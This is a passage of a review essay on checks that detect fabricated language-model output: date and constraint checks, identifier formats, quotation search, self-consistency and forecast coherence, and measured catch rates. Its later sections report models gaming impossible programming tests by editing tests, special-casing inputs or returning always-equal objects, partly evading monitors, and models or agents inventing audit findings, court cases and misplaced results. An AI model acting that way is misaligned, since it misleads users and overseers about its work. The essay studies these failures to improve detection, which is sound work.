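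According to *On Restricted Disjunctive Temporal Problems* (2018), the computing work grows only in proportion to the number of events multiplied by the number of limits, so a computer can check a report with 50 events and 200 limits in a fraction of a second. The check produces either a workable set of dates or a negative cycle, which identifies a group of conflicting statements.

Either/or statements are harder. If patients A and B shared a scanner, either A's scan ended before B's began or B's ended before A's began. A simple program can test both possibilities, but ten such statements give 1,024 combinations. Comin (2015) notes in *Hyper Temporal Networks* that the general problem involving such alternatives is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

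The harder practical step is probably turning prose into earliest and latest possible dates. "In spring" covers about three months, and ranges that wide rarely produce a contradiction. A program that reads the phrase too narrowly will raise false alarms.

### Dates hidden in identifiers

Some identifiers contain a date. Since April 2007, arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, has given each paper a number that starts with two digits for the year and two for the month. A number beginning with 2409 is from September 2024, and one beginning with 2413 is impossible. The date is followed by a dot and a serial number, which had four digits until the end of 2014 and has had five since, so a number from 2013 with five digits after the dot is also impossible.

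A model that has learned the format can easily avoid these errors, so the date encoded in a paper's number is more useful when compared with other dates. A report from June 2024 cannot cite a paper whose arXiv number begins with 2409 (September 2024), unless someone updated the report later.

Comparing the arXiv number with the publication year in a reference is less conclusive. A paper keeps its number when the authors revise it or a journal publishes it, so the number of a 2026 journal article may well begin with 2409. Authors can also post a paper years after publishing it elsewhere. The month can be slightly off too. For example, papers submitted after the afternoon of 28 December 2007 received numbers for January 2008.

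ISBNs give a vaguer clue about dates. An ISBN that begins with 979 has no ten-digit form, so it cannot appear in a copy printed in 1995, when all ISBNs had ten digits. But a reference may combine the year of the first edition with the ISBN of a later one.

### Rules for Wikidata and identity documents

*Wikidata Constraints on MARS (Extended Technical Report)* (2020) describes a constraint used in Wikidata, a free database that volunteers edit. The constraint subtracts one date in an entry from another and requires the result to lie between a minimum and a maximum. It could, for instance, require people to die between 0 and 150 years after their birth. In the graph, this would be two arrows between the times of birth and death. The constraint compares only two values in one entry, so it can't find a contradiction that runs through several entries. Another constraint requires linked entries,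 such as a teacher and a student, to have existed at the same time.

Wikidata treats a constraint violation as a sign that something is questionable, not as proof of an error, according to *Wikidata on MARS* (2020). *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (2021) measured how often statements broke rules about what type of thing a value may be. Fewer than 1% broke the normal rules, but up to 20% broke rules that Wikidata only suggests. Rates for date rules could be quite different.

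Police document examiners use similar rules. Schmidberger, Eberhardinger and colleagues (2025), in *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models*, worked with a system that checks scans of passports, driving licences and other papers. One of its simplest rules is that the issue date must not be in the future. The most complicated rule compares a document with all others of its type to see whether its number fits its issue date. This is only an implausibility check, because an office may issue documents from an old batch of forms after starting a newer one.

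The researchers had language models write such rules as short programs from plain-language descriptions. In their example, which they call imaginary, a German driving licence issued between March 2000 and March 2010 must be plastic. The program checks the country, document type and issue date. If the rule applies, the program flags any material other than plastic.

The researchers trained two small models, with 8 billion parameters each, on the system's code, existing rules and document records. At best, 30% of the programs the models wrote for a set of test rules gave exactly the right output. The models often got the opening part wrong, which checks whether the rule applies to a document. When the researchers changed that part so that it could no longer stop the program, the best score rose to 50%. Larger models would probably do better, but the opening part would still need careful review.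 If it let the plastic rule apply to a licence from 1998, the program could flag a genuine paper one. Even when a rule is correct, a document it flags may be genuine, so an expert still needs to examine it.

### How often models produce impossible timelines

Few studies have measured how often date checks catch fabricated output from current models, and those described here give no catch rate because they do not count how many fabricated records contain an impossible date. In *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models*, Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues (2026) built a test of whether each invented patient's notes are in time order, but they do not report how many patients passed.

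Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave five models, including GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 360 short narratives and asked how every pair of events related in time. The models described each pair in both directions, so a model that put *A* before *B* should also have put *B* after *A*. The two answers contradicted each other in 0.3% to 37.6% of pairs, depending on the model.

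The researchers also tested whole timelines by looking for cycles, much as in the trial example. People had drawn up the 360 reference timelines, and 32 of them were impossible, so a contradictory timeline is not a reliable sign of machine writing. The researchers then repaired the models' timelines by changing as few answers as they could. This made every timeline possible but hardly improved the accuracy of the answers.

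Older results suggest that models have become much better at putting events in order. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, asked models to sort historical events whose dates they knew. GPT-4.1 always sorted two events correctly, but it sorted five correctly only 45% of the time and never sorted twenty correctly. GPT-5 made no mistakes at any length tested when it used medium or high reasoning effort. However, DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, gave inconsistent answers when Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked it about the order of every pair in sets of 20 dated items. They had to discard between 1% and 10% of its answers, depending on the set, to remove all the cycles.

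Li and colleagues counted 0.44 timeline and plot errors per 10,000 words in long stories by GPT-4o and 0.024 in those by GPT-5, or about one per 420,000 words. These counts include faults unrelated to dates, such as abandoned plot lines. The true rates may be higher, because the AI model that counted the errors found only 60% of the errors the researchers had planted in other stories. Two professional novelists found about 20% of the planted errors.

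Many errors about time don't create an impossibility. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) reports 608 such errors in timelines that models built from 52 clinical notes. In 175 of them, the model gave a more specific time than it should have, for example for a medicine the patient took before admission. An invented date for such a medicine passes an impossibility check as long as it falls before the admission.

Das and colleagues found that a method based on prompting a model kept the original order of events in 40.0% of cases and the original intervals in 20.9%. Some of the altered histories are still possible. If two routine blood tests are swapped, for example, only a comparison with the original record would reveal the change.

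Their own system moves all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, which raised these figures to 81.8% and 97.8%. This keeps the intervals between dates the same, and if the shift is a multiple of seven days, the weekdays stay correct too. A record whose dates are all wrong by the same number of weeks therefore passes checks on intervals and weekdays, unless it mentions something with a fixed date.

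### When an impossible date is right

People record the same moment in different ways, so a sound record can look impossible:

| What the record says | Why it may be right |
|---|---|
| Someone in London was born in November 1700 and died in February 1700 | The English year began on 25 March until 1752, so February came after November |
| A Swedish letter bears the date 30 February 1712 | Sweden added that day once to return to an older calendar |
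| A computing job began at 18:00 and ended at 10:05 the same day | The start is in Tokyo time and the end in London summer time, so the job took five minutes |
| A paper from January 2026 cites an article from March 2026 | The journal put the article online months before the printed issue |
| A book from 1995 cites a study from 2003 | The text comes from a later edition |

The last two cases matter most for references. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, counts a wrong year as an error only if the difference is larger than the normal variation between a preprint and the final version. This avoids false alarms but lets through an invented reference whose year is only slightly off.

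The total of a negative cycle shows how much leeway the dates would need, which helps a checker judge whether an innocent explanation is likely. Time zones can account for at most 26 hours. Counting the first day of a trial as day 1 can account for one more day, since an 84-day trial that starts on 1 March then ends on 23 May instead of 24 May. Neither explains the nine missing days in the example. The old calendar could explain a gap of that size between two eighteenth-century letters, because London was 11 days behind Paris for most of the period before 1752, but it could not explain one in a modern trial.

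## Contradictions within an output, with its input and between repeated answers

A program can find conflicting dates and totals by arithmetic, but most outputs also make claims in words. A claim may contradict the text the user supplied, another sentence in the same output, or the model's answer when someone repeats the question. Contradictory statements cannot both be true, so a contradiction proves an error just as a wrong total does. Recognising one can be much harder, however, and a check needs much more computation when it has to compare meanings instead of characters.

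### Searching for a quotation

A quotation must occur in the text it is supposed to come from. If the user supplied that text, a program can check this with a string search, which looks for one run of characters inside another. The search takes a fraction of a second even for a long book.

The program first has to remove differences that do not matter:

1. It converts both texts to the same style of quotation marks, dashes and spaces.
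2. It rejoins words that a line break has split with a hyphen.
3. It cuts the quotation at any ellipsis or square bracket, since these mark places where the writer changed the original.
4. It searches for the remaining pieces in order.

Suppose a report contains the sentence "The trial enrolled 84 patients, of whom 12 withdrew because of nausea." The search would treat quotations from it as follows:

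| Quotation in the output | Result |
|---|---|
| "12 withdrew because of nausea" | Found |
| "12 withdrew because of severe nausea" | Not found |
| "The trial enrolled 84 patients … because of nausea" | Found in two pieces |
| "84 patients", as the number who finished the trial | Found, although the claim is false |

An invented quotation of two words might occur in a long report by chance, but an invented sentence almost never will. Searching the source for a quoted sentence is therefore a much stricter test than an ISBN's check digit, which one random number in ten passes. The search is weaker if the program tolerates small differences, for example to cope with a bad scan, because "12 withdrew" and "17 withdrew" differ by one character and leaving out "not" changes only a few. If the user did not supply the source, someone has to find it first, which makes the test a lookup.

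Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, studied a task in which a string search could test most of what the model reported. They planted three errors in each of a set of published papers: a misspelling, a reversed claim (such as "improvements" changed to "deteriorations") and an absurd phrase (such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain"). They then gave Gemini 3.0 Pro, now an older model, links to 60 of the papers and asked it to find the errors:

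| Papers per request | Papers in total | Planted errors | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| 3 or 7 | 10 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| 8 | 48 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

In the last group, the model reported absurd phrases that it had made up, including "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster". It gave a page number and an explanation for each, but none of the phrases appeared in any of the papers.

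A string search would have rejected every invented finding, as Parekh and colleagues point out. Anyone with the papers could have searched for "telepathic squirrel" in a few seconds. Parekh and colleagues also write that people who rely on such audits have "no available signal" to distinguish a fabricated one from a sound one. That is true only of someone who judges the audit by its appearance, since the invented findings were as fluent and well formatted as the real ones.

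The search would not have revealed the 140 planted errors that the model missed, and an audit that reported nothing would have passed. The search can also reject a partly correct finding, as in one paper where the planted phrase was "volcano dance" and the model reported "disco dance" in the same place. It also can't show whether a passage that does exist is an error. In one of the single-paper tests, the model reported six errors, none of which the researchers had planted. They left open whether the model had invented these errors or found faults in the original paper.

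It is unclear why the model did so badly in the last group. Parekh and colleagues describe a collapse at 48 documents, but each request covered only eight papers, and the model had found 15 of 21 errors in a batch of seven. One more paper seems unlikely to explain the difference. The researchers supplied every paper as a link and acknowledge that the model may have failed to open some. If so, it invented findings instead of reporting the failure, like the models that Sethi and colleagues tested with broken tools. Pasting the papers into the request would remove this possible cause and let a program search the text.

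### Contradictions inside one text

The court case *Mata v. Avianca* produced a well-known example of machine-written text that contradicts itself. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. One of his lawyers used ChatGPT for research, and the lawyers cited several court decisions that it had invented. When the judge demanded copies, they submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel (2023) imposed a $5,000 penalty and described what was wrong with the excerpts.

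In the invented decision "Varghese", Susan Varghese sues over the death of George Scaria Varghese, but the text then turns to a claim by Anish Varghese, who could not board an overbooked flight from Bangkok. The plaintiff files for bankruptcy under Chapter 7 of the US bankruptcy code, although a later passage refers to Chapter 13. Another invented decision, "Petersen", cites itself as a precedent. Castel concluded that the opening passages of "Varghese" alone would have shown the lawyers that the decision was "internally inconsistent and nonsensical".

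A reader notices these faults at once, but most are not strict contradictions. One court decision can cover several people's claims, and a debtor can convert a Chapter 7 case into a Chapter 13 case. "Varghese" looks invented because it explains neither change, so checking for these faults tests for implausibility. The self-citation in "Petersen" is much closer to impossible, because a judge cannot rely on a decision he or she is still writing. A program could find the self-citation by searching the body of the decision for the decision's own citation, ignoring page headers, where publishers often print it.

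Avianca's lawyers had discovered the problem differently, by searching for the cited cases and failing to find them. Looking up the docket number on "Varghese" also shows that it belongs to another case.

Checking a long text for contradictions takes a lot of computation if the checker compares every pair of sentences. A report with 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs. If a language model judged each pair and wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would raise about 50 false alarms. The checker could instead give a model the whole text and ask it to list the contradictions.

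Models miss many contradictions when checking long texts. Parekh and colleagues report that the best model in *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (2025) found 64% of the inconsistencies that experts had inserted into long technical documents. In their own tests, with up to seven papers per request, Gemini found only 6 of the 12 reversed claims, some of which had been changed as bluntly as from "robust" to "fragile".

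In the same document study, the models also flagged many passages that the experts had not altered, and on review most of these were real errors in the original papers. Human authors evidently contradict themselves too, which is a reason for caution about what a contradiction proves. The errors that Li and colleagues counted in machine-written stories suggest that newer models may contradict themselves less often than older ones.

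### Comparing an answer with a second attempt

An output that mentions each invented detail only once may never contradict itself. A checker can get around this by asking the model for the same detail again. Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, did this for short encyclopedic descriptions that models had written from memory. One example concerns the computer scientist William T. Freeman:

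1. A program takes a sentence from the description, "He was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States", and breaks it into a subject, a relation and the information that completes it.
2. The model receives the preceding text and the words "He" and "was born", but not the rest of the sentence. It has to fill the gap, and this time it writes "He was born in 1960."
3. A model judge explains whether the two sentences conflict, then answers yes or no.
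4. If they do, the judge removes the conflicting detail and leaves "William T. Freeman was born in the United States."

Freeman was born in 1957, so both dates were wrong. In 63% of ChatGPT's contradictions, neither sentence was true, so a checker should not assume that one of the two answers is right.

The method produced a contradiction for 15.7% of GPT-4's sentences and 22.9% of Vicuna-13B's, the weakest of the four models tested. These models date from 2023, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. The more durable finding is that many of the errors could not have been caught by lookup, since the researchers found nothing online that could confirm or refute the disputed detail in 35% of ChatGPT's contradictions.

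Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, reduced the number of repeated answers by asking only about particular facts. Their program, ConFactCheck, picks out names, dates and similar details, and a small model writes a question about each. In their example, a model writes that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. When asked separately for the years, it answers 1978, 1986 and 2022. A model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, compares the two answers and reports a mismatch.

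If the answers match, ConFactCheck checks how confident the model was. It takes the five most likely tokens at each position in the new answer and tests whether their probabilities are roughly equal. If they are, the program treats the fact as a hallucination even though the model repeated it. This step needs the token probabilities, which some companies do not provide for their models.

Gupta and colleagues tested ConFactCheck with two small models on trivia questions and biographies. They measured it by AUC-PR, which summarises what share of a detector's flags are right as it flags more answers. A perfect detector scores 1, and ConFactCheck scored between 0.66 and 0.86. An older method that compares each answer with 20 fresh ones did better in four of the eight comparisons and tied in another. ConFactCheck's main advantage is efficiency. It averaged 3.8 model calls per answer and took about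 9 seconds, while the older method made 20 calls and took 12 to 13 seconds.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because a detector that flags answers at random has an AUC-PR about equal to the share of answers that are hallucinated, and that share was high. In a separate test with the smallest of three other models, 65% of the answers to one set of questions were hallucinated, so random flagging would score about 0.65, and ConFactCheck scored 0.69. On another set it scored 0.63, clearly better than the 0.49 expected by chance. Choosing the facts carefully also made little difference, since asking about random words instead of names and dates changed the scores by at most 0.02.

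### Repeated programs, which need no judge

Programs are easier to compare than sentences because a computer can run them. In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), Valentin, Madadi and colleagues asked a model to write ten programs for the same task, ran them on 1,000 generated inputs and compared the results. If each input has only one right result and two programs give different results for the same input, at least one of them is wrong.

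The amount of disagreement also sets a minimum for the error rate. Let *E* be the probability that a randomly chosen program gives the wrong result for a randomly chosen input, and *I* the probability that two such programs disagree. They can disagree only if at least one is wrong, so *I* is at most 2*E*. For example, if pairs of programs disagree 30% of the time, the error rate is at least 15%.

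Across 16 models and two collections of short Python tasks, disagreement revealed 69% and 66% of the tasks on which a model had made errors. There were no false alarms. More programs per task raised the catch rate, as these figures for GPT-4o on 426 tasks show:

| Programs per task | Total cost | Faulty tasks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.76 | 40% |
| 10 | $8.81 | 72% |
| 50 | $43.95 | 81% |

The second program is the best value. Using fifty programs instead of ten costs another $35 and catches only nine more faulty tasks in every hundred.

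A disagreement does not show which program is wrong, so a user who received a correct program may still see a warning because another attempt failed. The absence of false alarms also depends on the tasks, because correct programs can disagree when a task allows several answers. If a user asks for a program that returns any prime number above 100, one correct program may return 101 and another 103. Ambiguous task descriptions cause the same problem.

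### Forecasts that cannot all be right

Nobody can look up whether a forecast for 2028 is correct, but forecasts of related events must still obey the rules of probability. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turns ten of these rules into tests. The simplest test checks that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 100%.

Suppose a model gives 60% to an event and also 60% to its not happening. If it treats these probabilities as fair prices, it will pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if it does not. A bettor can sell it both:

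| | The event happens | The event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Received for the two tickets | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Paid out on the first ticket | $1.00 | $0 |
| Paid out on the second ticket | $0 | $1.00 |
| Bettor's gain | $0.20 | $0.20 |

The bettor gains $0.20 whatever happens. If the model had given 40% to both, the bettor could have bought the two tickets for $0.80 and collected $1.

Paleka and colleagues use a stricter kind of betting in which the price moves as the bettor trades. Moving the price of a statement from *a* to *b* earns ln(*b*/*a*) if it proves true and ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)) if it proves false. In the example, the bettor does best by moving both prices from 60% to 50%. The true statement then loses the bettor 0.18 and the false one earns 0.22, a certain gain of about 0.04. For any event with probability *p* whose negation has probability *q*, the largest certain gain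 is:

gain = −2 ln[√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)]

The gain is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. Unlike the simple bet, this measure treats errors near 0% and 100% as more serious. Forecasts of 50% and 60% add up to 110%, while forecasts of 89% and 1% add up to 90%. A simple bet earns $0.10 in both cases, but the stricter measure gives 0.01 for the first pair and 0.06 for the second. The second error is more serious because an event with a true chance of 11% is eleven times as likely as the 1% forecast implies, which would matter a lot to someone insuring against it.

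The researchers counted a gain of 0.01 or more as a failure. By this standard, o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation test on more than half of the question pairs.

Other rules connect three or more forecasts. If a model gives a party a 50% chance of winning an election, and a new law a 40% chance of passing if that party wins, it must give a 20% chance that both happen. Any other figure would contradict the first two, but someone who reads only one of the forecasts would have no reason to suspect an error.

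To find out whether consistency says anything about accuracy, Paleka and colleagues also used questions whose answers were already known but dated from after the models' training. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The table shows how strongly the betting measure of inconsistency correlated with the Brier score across forecasters. A positive figure means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate:

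| Test | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| One event given another, as in the election example | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two events both happening | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| The same question in other words | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| An event and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten tests together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

With a second measure of inconsistency, the overall correlations were 0.85 and 0.66. Overall, consistency tracked accuracy fairly well, and somewhat better than the models' error rates on a general knowledge test did (0.55 and 0.38). On the news questions, though, forecasters that did better on the negation test were slightly less accurate. Because the correlations compare whole forecasters, each tested on many questions, they help someone choose between two models but do not give the probability that a particular inconsistent forecast is far off.

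### What a model judge costs

Contradictions in ordinary sentences depend on meaning. "She was born in Ohio" is compatible with "She was born in the United States" but not with "She was born in Texas", and the spelling doesn't show this. Most checks on sentences therefore use a model to judge them.

This makes them much more expensive than other impossibility checks. For Mündler and colleagues, finding the contradictions in a description took 79 times as many tokens as writing it. The descriptions averaged only 259 tokens, so the cost was still just four US cents per description at 2023 prices. The cost rises steeply with length, because the judge receives all the preceding text along with each sentence. A description ten times as long would need about a hundred times as many tokens.

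Any judge can also be wrong about whether two statements conflict. When ChatGPT judged its own descriptions, 84% of the contradictions it reported were real, and it found 83% of those that human annotators had identified. Vicuna-13B was right in 90% of its reports but found only 25% of the contradictions. These are old models, and newer judges are probably better, but they still make mistakes. A failed check of this kind is good evidence of an error but, unlike a wrong total, doesn't prove one.

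Some false alarms come from ambiguous questions. Gupta and colleagues give the example of "Who was the building named after?", which ConFactCheck generated without specifying the building. A model that answers about the wrong building will seem to contradict itself.

Forecasts have a similar problem. Comparing two probabilities takes only arithmetic, but the check needs related questions, which Paleka and colleagues generated with GPT-4o. A negation is easy to get slightly wrong. "Will the Democrat win?" and "Will the Republican win?" are not negations of each other, because a third candidate may win, so forecasts of 45% for each are consistent. The researchers had a model check each pair and discard those that were not true negations, which adds another model call and another chance of error.

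False alarms can also come from the reference answers used to score a detector. In one of ConFactCheck's tests, a model had to give the present name of an office building near the White House. It correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but added that it dated from 1952. The building was built between 1871 and 1888. ConFactCheck flagged the answer because of the date, but the scoring counted the flag as a false alarm because the reference answer contained only the building's name. Some detectors may therefore have a lower false-alarm rate than the one measured.

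### Consistent and wrong

The main objection to all these comparisons is that a model can give the same false answer every time. Castel records that Mata's lawyer asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese", a case it had invented, was real. ChatGPT replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available in two legal databases.

How much a repeated question reveals depends on how the model guesses. Suppose a model does not know someone's year of birth. If it picks evenly among ten years, two answers will differ 90% of the time. If it gives one wrong year 80% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over nine others, two answers will differ only about 36% of the time, but ten answers will include a disagreement 89% of the time. If it always gives the same wrong year, repeating the question will never reveal the error.

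In their programming tests, Valentin and colleagues found that when all the programs agreed, the average error rate was still 19% on one collection of tasks and 5% on the other. The rates for all tasks were 30% and 11%, so agreement was some evidence of correctness. But it was far from a guarantee, even on short exercises that beginners could attempt.

Misleading context can also make several answers wrong in the same way. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that a model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, the model's accuracy fell to 33.8%. If a false document stays in the prompt while a checker repeats the question, every answer may repeat the document's error. A model may also repeat its own error if it can see its first answer, so Mündler and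 colleagues left the original detail out of the second request.

Training or adjusting a model to be consistent does not solve the problem either. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove contradictions between related questions. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but they did not reliably improve on other rules or become more accurate. In the extreme case, a forecaster that answers 50% to every question satisfies seven of the ten rules without using any information about the world.

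The usual reply is that these checks, like the others, are meant to reject outputs, not to certify them. A contradiction exposes an error even in obscure details that a web search cannot settle, but that is no reason to trust a repeated answer.

It is better to ask different, related questions than to repeat the same one. A model can easily repeat an invented date, but it is harder for it to give compatible answers about who attended an invented event, what came before it and what followed. The forecasting results offer some support. Always answering 50% fails the rules about the probability of one event given another, which were among the rules that tracked accuracy best. Xu and colleagues found something similar for facts. Among questions that Qwen2.5 had always answered correctly, misleading context lowered accuracy by 16.0 points when the model also did well on related questions, and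 by 25.7 points when it did badly. However, their score counts how many of the related answers are right, so a checker needs the correct answers to calculate it.

A checker can also ask a different model the questions, as ConFactCheck allows. Two models are less likely to invent the same birth year independently, but they may have learned the same error from the same website. They may also disagree because the second model is wrong, so this method catches more fabrications but also raises more false alarms.

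## How much fabrication the checks catch

Researchers need to know which outputs are fabricated to measure a catch rate. They can plant errors in sound documents, label real output by hand, or set tasks that can't be solved honestly. Each method distorts the result differently.

### Planting errors

Planting faults is an easy way to test a checker, because whoever changes a figure knows which one is wrong. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a rule-based checker and two model judges looked for 553 planted faults in research claims, using the same recorded evidence. The checker caught all of them. One judge caught 61.8%, and the other, which could use a calculator, caught 57.7%.

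The perfect score mainly shows that the checker works as designed. People tend to plant errors that break an existing rule, so tests with planted errors overstate how much a checker would catch in practice. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026), which reports a test with 27 planted defects, states that its catch rate measures "detector triggering, not population sensitivity".

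Tests with planted errors can also understate how often the checks catch fabrication, since wholly invented accounts may break more rules than a single altered figure does. Even when Panda's 15 accounting rules caught a planted error, they identified the altered figure only 62.6% of the time.

### Labelling real output

Labelled output contains real model errors, but labelling takes a lot of work, so many researchers label only the outputs that a check has flagged. They can then measure the check's precision, the share of its flags that are right, but not its catch rate, because nobody has looked for the fabrications it missed. Even when people label everything, they probably overlook the subtlest fabrications, which makes the catch rate look too high.

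Reference answers can replace the labelling. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) compares ways of finding errors in a model's writing about chemistry. On molecular formulas, a rule-based checker caught 92% of the errors, but only 51% of its flags were right, even though it was partly a lookup against outside reference values. A model judge caught 71% of the errors, and 86% of its flags were right.

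*Can You Check That?* (2026) measures how often outputs that pass the checks are still wrong. A small model did computer-networking tasks, and checks that didn't require knowing the correct answer decided which outputs to accept. Between 5.6% and 30.0% of the accepted outputs were wrong, depending on the task. The lowest figure came from checks that looked for invented names and for parts of the request that the model had left out. These percentages can't be converted into catch rates without knowing how many outputs were wrong before the checks.

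### Tasks with no honest solution

The third method makes labelling unnecessary. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took programming tasks that come with automatic tests and changed the tests so that no correct program could pass. One task asks for a function that counts the whole numbers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, with a divisor of 3, only 12 and 18 qualify, so the correct answer is 2, but the altered test passes only if the function returns 3. A second kind of alteration adds a test that contradicts an existing one.

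The instructions tell the model to follow the task description, and to stop and report any faulty test. A model that passes a faulty test must have broken these instructions, so a pass works as an impossibility check with almost no false alarms. To confirm this for the larger tasks, which involve repairing real software, the researchers ran the original correct solution and the unrepaired code against each altered test. They discarded the task if either passed, which removed 8.8% of the tasks with a changed answer and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests.

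GPT-5, a 2025 model, passed 76% of the impossible repair tasks in which the expected answer had been changed and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On short exercises with a changed answer, it passed 2.9%. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote special code for the tested case, counted how often the test had called the function, or returned an object programmed to count as equal to anything.

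These rates are weak evidence of how often models cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. They also depend heavily on the wording of the request. On short exercises with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strictest one. When GPT-5 could stop and ask for human help, its rate on the contradictory repair tasks fell from 54% to 9%. Similarly, an "unknown" option stopped GPT-5.5 from inventing public reactions. Not every pass is a fabrication, since a model may openly explain that it changed a test.

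The method is better suited to measuring a monitor's catch rate, because every passing attempt is a known case of cheating. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models from 2025 read records of such attempts. The Claude models caught 86–89% of the cheating on the short exercises but only 42–65% on the repair tasks. In one case they missed, the cheating model had kept outdated behaviour that the task required it to remove, and justified this as "backward compatibility".

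### What is known for each check

The table separates measured rates from rates calculated for a model that invents values at random. A dash means that no study described so far measured the rate, or that the rate varies too much to calculate in general.

| Check | Measured catch rate | Calculated for random invention |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | 0 of 40 reactions invented by GPT-5.5 | 0% if enforced while the model writes |
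| Check digit of a 13-digit ISBN | – | 90% |
| Form of a DOI | At most 12 of 33 invented citations (36%) | – |
| Accounting rules | 52.8% of planted errors | – |
| GRIM, for a two-decimal mean | – | 90% with 10 people, 72% with 28, 0% with 100 or more |
| Recalculated *p*-values | Over 83% of inconsistent results in human papers | – |
| Speed-of-light bound | – | – |
| Weekday against date | – | 86% |
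| Order of two dates | – | 50% |
| Search for a quotation | Every invented finding in one failed audit | Nearly 100% for a whole sentence |
| Comparing ten programs for one task | 66–69% of tasks with errors | – |

Only the measured figures for schemas, DOIs and quotations concern material that a model invented. The 83% for *p*-values is a share of results already known to be inconsistent, so it doesn't measure how many invented results are inconsistent. The calculated rates are probably too high for current models, which can copy a real ISBN or work out a weekday.

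### Why the rates do not add up

A check can catch only the outputs it applies to. The check digit catches 90% of randomly invented ISBNs, so if one fabricated answer in five contains such an ISBN, it catches 18% of fabricated answers.

Different checks also catch many of the same faults. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a rule-based checker caught 71% of the faults planted in AI agents' work on clinical tasks, and a majority vote of model judges caught 87%. Together they caught 97%, 10 percentage points more than the judges alone. Two checks that miss faults independently should together catch 1 − (1 − 0.71)(1 − 0.87), or about 96%. The result is close to that, probably because rules and judges detect different things. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the faults but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory test.

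Adding checks that resemble each other helps much less. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (2026) concerns simulators written by language models, which predict what would happen if, say, work took a different route through a system. The simulators gave 277 wrong answers. Testing whether each simulator reproduced past records let 207 of these through, and two broader sets of tests let through 205 and 206. Most of the wrong answers involved a change in routing probabilities, which had never varied in the records. Tests aimed at such changes let only 5 through, though the system also declined to answer more questions.

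Overlap is worst when some fabrications can pass every check. Suppose that half of all fabrications come from models that calculate every total and date correctly from invented data, and that each check catches 60% of the other half. Each check then has a catch rate of 30%, but adding more of them soon stops helping:

| Number of checks | Sum of the rates | Caught if the checks miss independently | Caught if half of fabrications pass everything |
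|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 60% | 51% | 42% |
| 5 | 150% | 83% | 49% |
| 10 | 300% | 97% | 50% |

False alarms keep increasing as checks are added. If each check wrongly fails 1% of sound outputs, independently of the others, five checks together fail 4.9% of them and ten fail 9.6%. In the last column, going from five checks to ten would nearly double the false alarms and catch less than one more fabrication in a hundred.

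### Real numbers in the wrong place

The most detailed evidence on what impossibility checks miss comes from papers by AI research agents. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents 15 open problems that scientists had proposed as follow-ups to their own papers. Each agent ran experiments and wrote a paper on every problem. A model judge, GPT-6-Astra, failed 114 of the 135 papers on integrity, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

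That could mean the agents had invented their results. In October 2026, Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this by tracing individual numbers through the agents' files. They labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers:

| Label | Meaning | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | The files give this number for the result described | 158 |
| Wrong source | The number belongs to another experiment, metric or run | 47 |
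| Not found | Nothing in the files supports the number | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting or was extracted by mistake | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) came from the wrong source. The researchers had deliberately sampled many numbers that their program could trace, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%. One paper reported an error of 0.045 that was the standard deviation from a different experiment. Another reported, as its new method's score, the score of the method it was supposed to improve on. In a third, the only match for a reported multiplier of 1.57 was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

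Even the six numbers without a source may not be fabrications. Some came from earlier literature, and the agent may have calculated others without saving them. The annotators were members of the research team, although they agreed on 94% of the 48 claims they both labelled. All the papers came from one benchmark, so the share could differ elsewhere.

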